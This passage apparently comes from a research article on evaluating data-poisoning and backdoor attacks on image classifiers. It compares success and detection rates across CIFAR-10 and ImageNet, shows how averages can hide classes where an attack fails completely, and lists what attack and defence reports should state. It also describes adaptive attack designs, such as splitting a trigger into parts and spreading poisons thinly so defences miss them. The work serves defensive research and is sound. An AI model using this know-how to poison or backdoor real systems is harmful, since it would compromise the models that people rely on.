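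A more recent experiment by Xu and colleagues used a much smaller encoder, a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100. They froze its feature layers and trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The clean networks classified every victim image correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7% of the low-EPA images and 49.8% of the high-EPA images. Feature collision succeeded on 28.4% and 1.2%, respectively.

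Pretraining therefore doesn't make all images equally easy or hard to attack. But neither experiment measured how attack success on a CLIP encoder varies by target class, so the class differences seen on CIFAR-10 may not apply to CLIP.

### What can CIFAR-10 results say about ImageNet?

Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet changes the number of classes, the size of the images and the number of images per class at once, and an attack's success can rise or fall. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests, BadNets succeeded 69% of the time on CIFAR-10 with five poisons, or 0.01% of the training set. On ImageNet, it succeeded 3% of the time with 100 poisons, a similar share of the training set. The IU backdoor instead succeeded much more often on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 with the same number of poisons per class.

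Detection can also vary by dataset. Lukas and Kerschbaum measured how often their detector gave a poisoned network a higher suspicion score than a clean one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. For BadNets attacks that succeeded at least 97% of the time, the detector did so 76% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 97% on ImageNet. A detector that looks mediocre on CIFAR-10 may therefore still be useful on ImageNet, at least against this attack.

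CIFAR-10 is useful for testing how an attack works, for example whether it still works when images are mirrored or whether it needs several surrogate models. It is less useful for finding rare failures. If an attack fails on 1% of all possible target classes, a test with ten randomly chosen classes would include none of the failing classes about 90% of the time. Researchers could learn more by using subsets of ImageNet with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes and keeping the image size, images per class and poisons per class the same.

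### When an average of 80% includes complete failures

Three hypothetical backdoors each have 1,000 target classes. The attacker tests every target class on 50 images, making 50,000 attempts per backdoor. All three backdoors have the same average success rate.

| Success on the 1,000 classes | Average | Median | Average for the worst 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every class | 80% | 80% | 80% |
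| 100% on 800, 0% on 200 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 100% on 600, 50% on 400 | 80% | 100% | 50% |

The second backdoor is useless to an attacker who wants one of the 200 failed classes, but an attacker who would accept any of several classes might prefer it, because it works every time for most classes. Even the average and median together don't distinguish the second backdoor from the third.

The universal backdoor's average success rate of 80.1%, with two poisoned images per class, leaves the same uncertainty. Half the classes reached at least 98%, so the other half must have averaged about 60% to 62%. The attack failed completely for at least one class, and could have failed completely for as many as 199.

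Averages can also make a defence look safer than it is. If a defence lowers the average success rate from 80% to 8% across 1,000 classes, it may have weakened the attack on every class, or it may have stopped the attack on 920 classes and left the other 80 completely vulnerable. An attacker who can test the finished network would choose one of those 80.

### What a report should state

A report on an attack or defence should let readers see which classes the result covers. It should state:

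- the origin, source and target classes, and whether the researchers chose them at random, tested every class or picked particular ones;
- the number of poisons in each class, along with their share of that class and of the whole training set;
- the success rate for each target class, the number of attempts behind it, and how often a clean network already gives the answer the attacker wants;
- the results for each source class too, if the attack depends on what the image shows; and
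- the worst cases, including any classes on which the attack or defence fails completely.

When there are many classes, a chart of the success rates and a downloadable table would be easier to use than a long list. For attacks without a trigger, researchers can't test every pair of ImageNet classes, because each attempt requires training another network. They can instead draw pairs at random and report results on several victim images for each pair.

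"Worst case" needs a definition because it means different things for attacks and defences. Xu and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the images with the highest EPA, which are usually the hardest to attack. This shows how reliable an attack is. A defence should instead be tested on the images and classes where attacks still succeed most often, because a low success rate on hard images doesn't protect someone whose photograph is easy to attack.

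A defence should also be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed such an attack against their own repair method by dividing the trigger into eight parts. Each poisoned image contains one part, but the attacker can add several parts to an image at test time. Even when the repair method used 5% of the clean data, the attack still succeeded at least 35% of the time. However, their detector could easily recognise the poisoned network.

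A suitable test for defences that compare images within a class would spread the poisons so thinly across classes that none contains a visible group of them. A test for defences that look for one unusual target class would instead attack many classes at once.
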